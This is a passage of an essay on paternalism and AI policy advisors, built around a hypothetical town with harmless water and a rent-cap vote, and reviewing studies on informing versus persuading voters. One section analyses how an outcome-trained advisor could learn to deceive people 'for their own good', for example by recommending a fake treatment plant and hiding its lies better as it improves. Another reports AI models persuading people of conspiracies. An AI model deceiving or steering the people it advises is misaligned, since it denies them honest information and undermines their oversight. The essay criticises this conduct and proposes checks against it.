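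Many people don't seem to mind paternalism. The Loop reports that people may even prefer compulsory measures when the aim is personal safety or health, although it matters to them whether their own party proposed the measure. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments in three countries on soft interventions, which steer people without forbidding anything. Most participants accepted them, but a substantial proportion opposed them and wanted the government only to provide information. The majority's consent does not make the interventions less insulting to that group, and that consent may not last if the other party takes over the policy.

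Estlund objects that knowing best does not give anyone authority. The ten risk assessors know more about the water than the residents do, but nobody chose them to set the town's budget. The director's authority comes from the people who appointed her and can dismiss her, and an AI advisor's accuracy gives it no authority of its own.

A third objection is that officials make mistakes too. Research on how people misjudge risks, give in to temptation and put things off has encouraged governments to protect people from their own errors. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, reply that officials have the same weaknesses. They cite a review of behavioural economics articles which found that 95.5% of those proposing paternalistic policies did not analyse policymakers' own thinking.

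Officials may even have less reason than individuals to correct their mistakes, because a regulator suffers very little from making a bad rule, while people suffer most of the consequences of their own bad choices. Viscusi and Gayer add that officials could use evidence of people's errors as an excuse to increase their own control or to favour a powerful lobby. In an article for the Cato Institute, the economist Edward Glaeser similarly argues that flaws in human thinking should make people more wary of trusting government.

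Viscusi and Gayer's main example is a set of American rules on the energy efficiency of cars and appliances. They found that agencies justified these rules mainly by claiming that consumers choose irrationally, and only incidentally by the effect on pollution. Consumers often turn down appliances that would save them money later. Some may have misjudged their electricity bills, but others may be short of cash or about to move house. A rule that treats them all as mistaken overrides people who chose sensibly.

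This objection applies equally to public endorsement because, as Viscusi and Gayer point out, voters have the same biases. Their argument best supports leaving decisions to individuals where possible. In Happyville, each household could buy its own filter, and nobody would have to pay for filters just because other people were afraid. But a city can't let each household choose its own rent law, so it has to rely on voters or officials despite their flaws.

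An AI advisor may not face some of these pressures, since it doesn't stand for re-election. But it can have biases of its own, as the tests of economic forecasts and voting advice suggest, and the officials who decide whether to follow its advice still have theirs.

### Whether giving advice avoids the objection

A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking isn't being paternalistic, because she is only giving advice and the patient can ignore it. The same is true of an AI advisor that tells voters what a rent cap is likely to do. But if it advises a minister, the tenants affected can't choose to ignore the advice, and the minister may use it as a reason to override them.

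Another defence is that correcting people's beliefs about how to reach their goals doesn't change the goals themselves. The residents of Happyville want to avoid cancer, and the cleanup won't help them do that. John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century philosopher, similarly argued that an official may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

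Mill's example assumes there is no time for a warning. Happyville's residents have heard, understood and rejected many warnings, so the director can no longer say she is only filling a gap in their knowledge. People may also want more from a policy than its most obvious purpose. A resident might want the cleanup partly because she thinks a town should act when its people are afraid. An advisor that judged the cleanup only by cancer rates would replace one of the resident's goals, much as the AI trustee ignored Margaret's belief in self-reliance when it supported a pension on her behalf.

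The most persuasive defence is that a public policy also binds people who do not share the mistake. Suppose now that only 650 of Happyville's 1,000 residents are afraid of the water, and that everyone would have to pay $350 a year for the cleanup, or $350,000 in total. The cleanup is worth $650,000 by the residents' own beliefs but only $260,000 (650 × $400) by the paternalist's calculation. The other 350 residents would together pay $122,500 a year to treat water they know is safe.

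A director who refuses the cleanup for the sake of those 350 people is protecting them from other people's mistake, which is not paternalism. Caplan similarly argues that the right to make one's own mistakes doesn't extend to voting. But because a policy binds everyone, democrats also argue that everyone should have an equal say in it. Instead of alleging paternalism, the 650 could complain that the director had made a decision that belonged to the whole town. That complaint would be serious if the town had already voted for the cleanup.

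### Why an advisor might learn to lie for people's good

An advisor trained on outcomes could find ways to bypass people's judgement while leaving the formal decision to them. Kazeev and Phan warn that such a system would learn that false beliefs can be useful. Patients who are too confident in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, and runners who overrate their chances may train harder for a marathon. Leaving out a fact may persuade someone to abandon a doomed business. As with hindsight feedback, training on results alone doesn't reward honesty, so the system would learn to deceive people for their own good, which Kazeev and Phan call the mirror image of sycophancy.

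Suppose that for $20 per resident, Happyville's director could build a fake treatment plant that did nothing to the water. If the residents believed it worked, they would stop worrying and stop buying bottled water, just as they would with the real one.

| Option | Benefit per resident | Cost per resident | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Real plant | $400 | $350 | $50 |
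| Fake plant | $400 | $20 | $380 |

An advisor that maximised welfare under its own forecast would recommend the fake plant. Its developers could try to discourage this by penalising each lie, but a penalty of $200 per resident would still leave the fake plant ahead by $130.

A better forecast might solve the problem, because it would include the risk of being caught. Suppose being caught would cost the town $1,000 per resident, mostly in lost trust. The fake plant would then be worse than the real one if the chance of being caught were above 33%. Below that, the advisor would still recommend lying, and it would do so more often as it got better at hiding its lies.

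This is why Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint. Their rule excludes the fake plant, so the advisor must choose between the real plant and doing nothing. If it recommends the real plant, it must also say that the contaminant appears to be harmless. They would apply the rule even if humanity's idealised wishes, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, favoured a well-meant deception.

The constraint works only as well as developers can check it. Kazeev and Phan's test can detect an advisor that says what it does not believe, but not one that believes a bad forecast.

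### When advice becomes steering

An honest advisor can still influence people through what it chooses to stress. In Portney's story, the risk assessors say nobody could ever prove the substance in the water harmless, but they would stake their reputations that it is. One truthful memo could begin with the ten leading experts' finding of no danger, and another with their admission that they cannot prove the water is safe. An advisor trained on results would learn which opening produced the decision it favoured.

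When honesty and a good outcome conflict, Kazeev and Phan give an AI system the same freedom as an honest doctor, who can choose how to frame information, what to emphasise and when to bring it up. But they count strategic omission as deception. In a long policy memo, the difference between emphasis and omission can be small, because a fact in an appendix is technically present even if no minister will read it. A reasonable test is whether readers would feel misled if they learned why the advisor had arranged the facts as it did. Officials could also ask for a second memo that uses the same evidence to make the best case against the recommendation.

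Users can ask for one-sided material themselves. Kazeev and Phan accept that an AI system should help write a sales pitch, as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial, since people would abandon an assistant that refused. By that standard, a minister could ask an honest AI system to write a persuasive leaflet for a rent cap, and opponents of the cap could ask the same system to write one against it. Readers would need to know who had asked for each leaflet.

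Laws can also require omissions. The European Union's "right to be forgotten", for example, obliges search engines to remove some results about individuals. Kazeev and Phan want an AI system to read such requirements as narrowly as the law allows and to say when one has affected an answer. If the law forbids that disclosure, the developer should publish a description of the kinds of rules it applies. When a law demands a false statement, the system should decline to discuss the subject if it can. These rules would matter a great deal if a government ran the advisor and wanted to suppress an embarrassing forecast.

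Advice can also become steering because officials rely on it too heavily. Albania's Constitutional Court stressed that using AI cannot transfer public powers, but a minister who signs whatever the advisor recommends has transferred them in practice. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this has happened, since officials should follow good advice. To find out, a government could tell officials that some memos will contain deliberate errors and count how many they catch. If they accept 98 of 100 ordinary memos and nine of ten flawed ones, they have mostly stopped judging for themselves. Officials could also write down their own view before they read the advisor's, so they notice when the advice changes their minds.

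### What developers' rules say about agency and honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have each published rules for how their models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised OpenAI's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. The model should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

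The word "ordinarily" matters in a case like Happyville, where the residents' instruction is to build the plant but what they value is their health. A model would act as a delegate if it followed the instruction, and more like a trustee if it set the instruction aside to serve their health. Under OpenAI's rule, the model would start from the instruction and need a good reason to depart from it.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being while respecting their right to make decisions within their own purview. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's. It rules out even white lies, so a fake treatment plant would clearly violate it. Honesty is not formally one of the constitution's absolute constraints, but Anthropic says it is almost one, which brings the constitution close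 to Kazeev and Phan's proposal.

The constitution also covers influence without lying. Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame bad news kindly, but it should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, that is a warning sign. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic wants it to be careful about promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves. On contested political questions it should be balanced by default, but where the evidence is clear it should say so, even if the answer is unwelcome.

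For the rent cap, this would mean plainly stating the likely effect on housing supply and leaving tenants to decide how much security is worth. The rule about people's own purview helps less with the final decision. It clearly covers a tenant deciding whether to sign a lease, but a housing law isn't within any one person's purview, and the people it affects will want different things.

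## Whether informing people changes what they endorse

The case for informing people first depends on two steps. Accurate information has to change what people expect a policy to do, and the new expectation has to change which policy they support. A tenant who reads that a rent cap will shrink the supply of homes may not believe it, or she may believe it and still vote for the cap because she wants a secure tenancy. Experiments that measure beliefs and support separately can show which step fails.

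### Teaching people about housing supply

Elmendorf and colleagues found that most people hold their beliefs about housing supply weakly, which suggests those beliefs should be easy to change. In a follow-up study, *Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?*, the same researchers showed people one of four messages in favour of building: a written summary of economic research, a comparison of housing to the market for used cars, an advocacy group's video that compared housing to a game of musical chairs with too few chairs, or a written summary of that video.

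California YIMBY's *Cruel Musical Chairs* (2024) reports that all four messages made people less sceptical that new homes lower prices, with about twice the effect of a typical economics lesson. But only the video and the research summary significantly increased support for building market-rate homes. California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, puts the video's effect on support at 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion past about 14% of other people. The study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024), gives a slightly lower range of 0.15 to 0.3 for the significant effects on understanding and support.

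Homeowners responded as much as renters did, although cheaper housing would reduce the value of their homes. The messages did not significantly change how many people wrote to their lawmakers. An unplanned analysis suggests that the video increased the number of messages asking lawmakers for more market-rate housing.

The written summary made the same argument as the video and changed beliefs, but it had no significant effect on support. Some of the video's effect on support therefore probably came from its presentation rather than from what it taught.

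One of the researchers, Nall (2025), thinks new economic evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people who deny that supply and demand apply to housing (*Can Economic Fact-Checking Remedy Incorrect Beliefs About Housing Markets?*). His own experiment looks more encouraging, but its participants heard only one side, and in a real campaign opponents of building would reply.

### A short video on who pays a tax

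For *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments* (2026), Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,817 American adults in spring 2023. They described four ways to cut power plants' greenhouse gas emissions by 20%: a tax on consumers' electricity, a tax on power plants, a market in pollution permits, and a standard that limits each plant's emissions rate. Respondents liked the standard best and the consumer tax least. About 70% said the effect on electricity bills influenced their ranking.

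Economists, by contrast, usually expect power companies to pass a tax on to their customers, so it should matter little whether the companies or the customers send the money to the government. They also expect standards to cost more than taxes or permits for the same cut in emissions, because a standard makes every plant meet the same limit, even where cutting pollution is expensive.

A quarter of the participants watched a three-minute video on the first point before answering, and another quarter watched one on the second. The rest saw a video only at the end. Among those who had not yet seen a video, 43% thought the two taxes would have about the same effect on bills (within $5 a month). The first video raised this to 64%, close to the 61% of environmental economists who thought so. The tax on power plants was 13 percentage points more popular than the tax on consumers without the video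 (27% versus 14%), but only 2 points more popular with it.

The gap closed because support for the consumer tax rose while support for the tax on power plants fell. Support for standards also fell, perhaps because people realised that companies would pass on those costs too. The video made people's views more consistent but did not increase their support for climate policy overall.

The second video mostly failed to inform people. The share who could say which of two factories would cut its pollution more in response to a tax rose only from 64% to 71%. The video had no significant effect on what people expected to happen to bills, and the rankings were the only measure of support that shifted. When the researchers had an AI model grade participants' descriptions of the videos, 56% showed a good understanding of the first video and 13% of the second. The second video did change beliefs about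 bills among college graduates, so a longer or simpler lesson might have reached more people.

Even the first video taught something that experts dispute. A third of the economists expected the consumer tax to raise bills by at least $5 more than the tax on power plants. The reason economists suggested most often was that state regulators might stop electricity companies from passing on a tax.

The first video persuaded about 37% of the people who did not already see the two taxes as equivalent ((64 − 43)/(100 − 43)). If a housing briefing persuaded the same share of the majority in the invented city, support for new building would rise from 35% to 59% (35 + 0.37 × 65), and the rent cap would lose. In the version where half of that majority also want the secure tenancy that only the cap provides, learning the facts would not change those households' votes, so support for building would rise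 only to 47% and the cap would still win.

### When people learn and keep their opinion

Germany's heating law of 2023 phases out oil and gas heating, and it was unpopular from the start. Many commentators blamed poor communication, and the minister responsible admitted that some of the communication had been poor. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025) tested this explanation in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, using a sample of 2,668 German homeowners and landlords in early 2024. One group read a balanced 161-word summary of the law's deadlines, fines and subsidies. A second group read extracts that made the law seem strict, a third read extracts that made it seem lenient, and a fourth read nothing.

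The full summary taught people only a little. On a 12-question quiz, they got one more answer right than people who had read nothing. Those people scored 6.2, and random yes-or-no answers would have scored 6. None of the texts significantly changed how sensible people thought the law was, what heating they planned to install, or how much of a possible €100 prize they gave to a climate charity. The full summary's estimated effect on how sensible people thought the law was, rated on a five-point scale, was a fall of 0.04 points. The margin of error allows a rise of at most about 0.1 points, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the housing video's reported effect on support.

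People who put the environment first among the government's priorities rated the law 0.87 points higher than others did. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann conclude that ideology outweighs knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the summary described what the law required but not what it would achieve. Someone who thinks the law is expensive and useless can learn the date of the ban and the size of the fine and still have no reason to reconsider. Good and bad news may also have cancelled out, since people who knew about the fines tended to approve of the law less and those who knew about the subsidies tended to approve of it more.

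Explanations of how a policy works may change what people endorse more than facts of this kind do. In *Understanding economic policies*, Stantcheva (2020) surveyed about 2,000 Americans on each of four policies and showed some of them videos. One video explained who gains and who loses, another the economic costs, and a third covered both. On trade, the combined video strengthened people's belief that trade lowers prices and encourages innovation. It also increased their support for raising taxes to fund retraining and direct assistance for displaced workers, instead of restricting trade.

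The health insurance videos made people more convinced of the benefits of insurance, but no more likely to favour wider access or a single public insurer. Democrats and Republicans already agreed on many of those benefits. They disagreed about whether to help low-income households pay, and a video about the effects of insurance could not resolve that disagreement. *Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2020) similarly traces the gap between the parties on taxes to their views of fairness and of government, not to what they think taxes do to the economy.

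People can check the reasoning in an explanation for themselves, but with a bare figure they have to trust whoever supplied it. French opponents of the carbon tax, for example, mostly dismissed estimates showing that they would gain. People can also apply an explanation to other policies, as Jiang and colleagues' participants may have done when a video about taxes lowered their opinion of standards. But they have to understand the explanation, and it has to concern something they care about, such as their electricity bill.

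### Living under a price cap

In *Why Do Citizens Support Price Controls?*, Maldonado and Sautua (2026) compared information with experience in a laboratory market in Bogotá. Their 821 participants, all university students, shopped in groups of four for an imaginary product worth 11 or 12 tokens to them, depending on the round. In the free market, the price was 9 tokens and everyone could buy. Under a price cap of 7 tokens, some of the computer-run sellers could not cover their costs, so only the two buyers who valued the product at 12 tokens could get it.

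After eight rounds of the free market, participants predicted how many people could buy under the cap and chose which system to use later. One set then saw a chart of another group's purchases under the cap, in which two of the four buyers succeeded in every round. Another set played eight rounds under the cap themselves. Both sets then predicted and chose again.

| | Expected the cap to make buying harder | Chose the cap |
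|---|---|---|
| Saw the chart | 40% before, 57% after | 80% before, 62% after |
| Played under the cap | 54% before, 88% after | 76% before, 41% after |

Experience changed both beliefs and choices about twice as much as information did. It also had an effect when participants experienced the two systems in the opposite order, although 50% of that group still chose the cap at the end.

The experiment also tested Caplan's argument that people indulge in pleasant beliefs when their own choice has no consequences. One person in each group made the decision for everyone, while the other three made choices they knew would not count. Among those who at first thought the cap would not make buying harder, 82% of the deciders changed their minds, compared with 64% of the others. Afterwards, 43% of these deciders chose the cap, compared with 60% of the others. The difference in choices was smaller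 when the researchers put back participants they had excluded for inconsistent answers.

Buyers gained the same on average with or without the cap, so Maldonado and Sautua go too far in reading the continuing support for it as a sign of self-serving beliefs. In eight rounds of the free market, a buyer gained 2 tokens four times and 3 tokens four times, for a total of 20. Under the cap, the same buyer gained 5 tokens four times and nothing four times, which is also 20. The cap hurt only the sellers, who were computer programs. A participant who understood everything could reasonably have chosen either system, so the predictions about shortages are better evidence of learning than the choices are.

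A city would struggle to give its voters this kind of experience with a rent cap, because the drawbacks take years to appear. It could more easily reproduce the responsibility, by giving a group of citizens time to study a decision and then letting their vote count.

### Results from deliberative polls

Deliberative polls give people much more than a three-minute video, and three well-known examples produced large changes.

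| Poll | Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1996–1998, average of eight polls | Would pay more for renewable energy | 52% | 84% |
| Texas, 1996–1998, average of eight polls | Would pay more for energy efficiency | 43% | 73% |
| South Korea, 2017 | Finish two half-built nuclear reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| South Korea, 2017 | Abandon the reactors | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| United States, 2019, Democrats only | Give every newborn a government savings bond | 62% | 21% |

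Electricity companies held the Texas polls with their customers. In the first, the share who wanted renewables as the company's first choice fell from about two-thirds to about one-sixth, while the share who put energy efficiency first rose from about a tenth to nearly half. Customers seem to have concluded that renewables were worth paying for but that saving energy should come first, so the polls were less simple a victory for renewable energy than they appear. A company could have cited the first conclusion to support a plan for renewables, or the second to support a plan for efficiency.

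In South Korea, 471 citizens deliberated on whether to finish building the reactors. Support for finishing them rose from 36.6% to 59.5%, but more than a third of participants had been undecided in the first survey. Among those who already had an opinion, 57% had wanted to finish the reactors, close to the final share, so deliberation mainly helped people make up their minds. The government then resumed construction, although the president had campaigned on stopping it.

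The American poll, America in One Room, brought 523 voters to Texas. Its organisers also surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home. That group's opinions changed much less, so the news, or simply answering the questions twice, is unlikely to have caused the participants' shift.

Critics object that the people who attend are not typical. Of about 20,000 South Koreans in the first survey, only about 6,000 were willing to take part. Organisers can choose participants who match the population in age, sex and initial opinion, but it is harder to match curiosity or willingness to reconsider. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that who takes part affects the results. They also surveyed 1,899 people from an online panel that anyone can join, and their harder video had more effect there than in the representative sample. Adjusting for differences such as age and education removed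 only part of that gap.

The organisers' choices can also influence the result. The Texas companies paid for their own polls, though representatives of consumer and environmental groups helped check the material. The South Korean result is harder to attribute to the organisers' influence, because it went against the president's stated position.

The most serious problem may be that most people remain uninformed when only a small group deliberates. In 2007, a citizens' assembly in Ontario, Canada, recommended a new voting system by 94 votes to 8 after months of study. About 63% of voters, most of whom had not studied the question, then rejected it in a referendum.

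### AI as the informant

The best-known evidence that talking to an AI system can change minds concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their mind. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

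A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), looked for the cause of the effect by repeating the conversations and changing one part at a time. In one version, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and in a third, they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The study attributes the effect to the facts in the AI's replies.

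Policy beliefs may be harder to correct, because forecasts are less certain than facts about the past and people's support also depends on their values. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 93% of an initial sample of 2,414 Americans held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim or that trade deficits make a country poorer. In the main experiment, 2,144 people discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was politically biased.

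*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which a general warning made people harder to persuade when they then talked to an AI system that tried to shift their views. But a warning that makes people doubt everything an AI system tells them will make them harder to talk out of false beliefs as well as true ones.

Some wariness is sensible because people in large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues responded to what looked like information, whether or not it was true. AI was more persuasive when told to pack its replies with facts and evidence than when told to use other strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values. Tailoring messages to the individual added little. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

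These effects also faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs, with about two-fifths remaining after a month. One reason may be that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, while few keep arguing about a conspiracy theory after a conversation has undermined it. There is less evidence on how long the effects of economics lessons last. Jiang and colleagues, Maldonado and Sautua, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann all measured opinions in the same session as the lesson. Beliefs about housing supply are so unstable that a video could easily change them briefly.

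### How to tell informing from persuading

A change in opinion does not show that people are better informed, because a skilled persuader can produce the same change with false claims. In a 2026 study of about 2,700 Americans, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories.

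This suggests a test for an AI policy advisor. Developers could run the advisor twice on similar groups of people, once arguing for new building and once for the rent cap, with the same rules on accuracy. Suppose that its persuasive skill moves people by k points towards whichever side it takes, and that the evidence adds e points when it argues for building and subtracts e when it argues for the cap. If support moves 12 points towards building in the first run and 10 points towards the cap in the second, then

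k + e = 12 and k − e = 10, so k = 11 and e = 1.

Nearly all of the effect would then come from skill. If the movements were 12 and 2, the evidence would account for 5 points and skill for 7. Real effects will not divide this neatly, but an advisor that can persuade people of either policy equally well is not helping them judge which is better.

It also helps to test knowledge as well as opinion, because if a briefing works by informing people, those who learned the most should account for most of the change in support. The test should include facts that count against the recommended policy, such as the noise of construction or the cap's benefits for sitting tenants, so that people given a one-sided briefing score badly. It should also have people apply what they learned to a case the briefing did not cover. Someone who has only absorbed the message that building is good will struggle to explain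 why a single tower might not lower rents on its own street.

In a separate survey of 1,914 people, Jiang and colleagues told some participants that researchers would scrutinise their answers and others that their answers would be anonymous. The videos had the same effect on both groups, so people were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also compared people who trusted experts completely with those who did not. The effect of the video on who pays a tax did not depend on trust, as one would expect if people had followed the argument. The harder video had a larger effect on people who trusted experts completely, so some of them may have accepted its conclusion without understanding the reasons.

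These checks don't help if the briefing is wrong or leaves out something important, so supporters of each policy should be able to correct it before anyone reads it. During the conversation, an opposing expert or a second AI system could argue the other side from the same evidence. Organisers can ask people again a month later, after both campaigns have had time to reply.

The people who train the advisor could reward it for improving people's scores on a knowledge test that both sides agreed on in advance, but they should not reward it for changing anyone's vote. The advisor would then have succeeded with a tenant who can explain why a rent cap will probably reduce the supply of homes, but who votes for the cap anyway because she wants to stay where she is.
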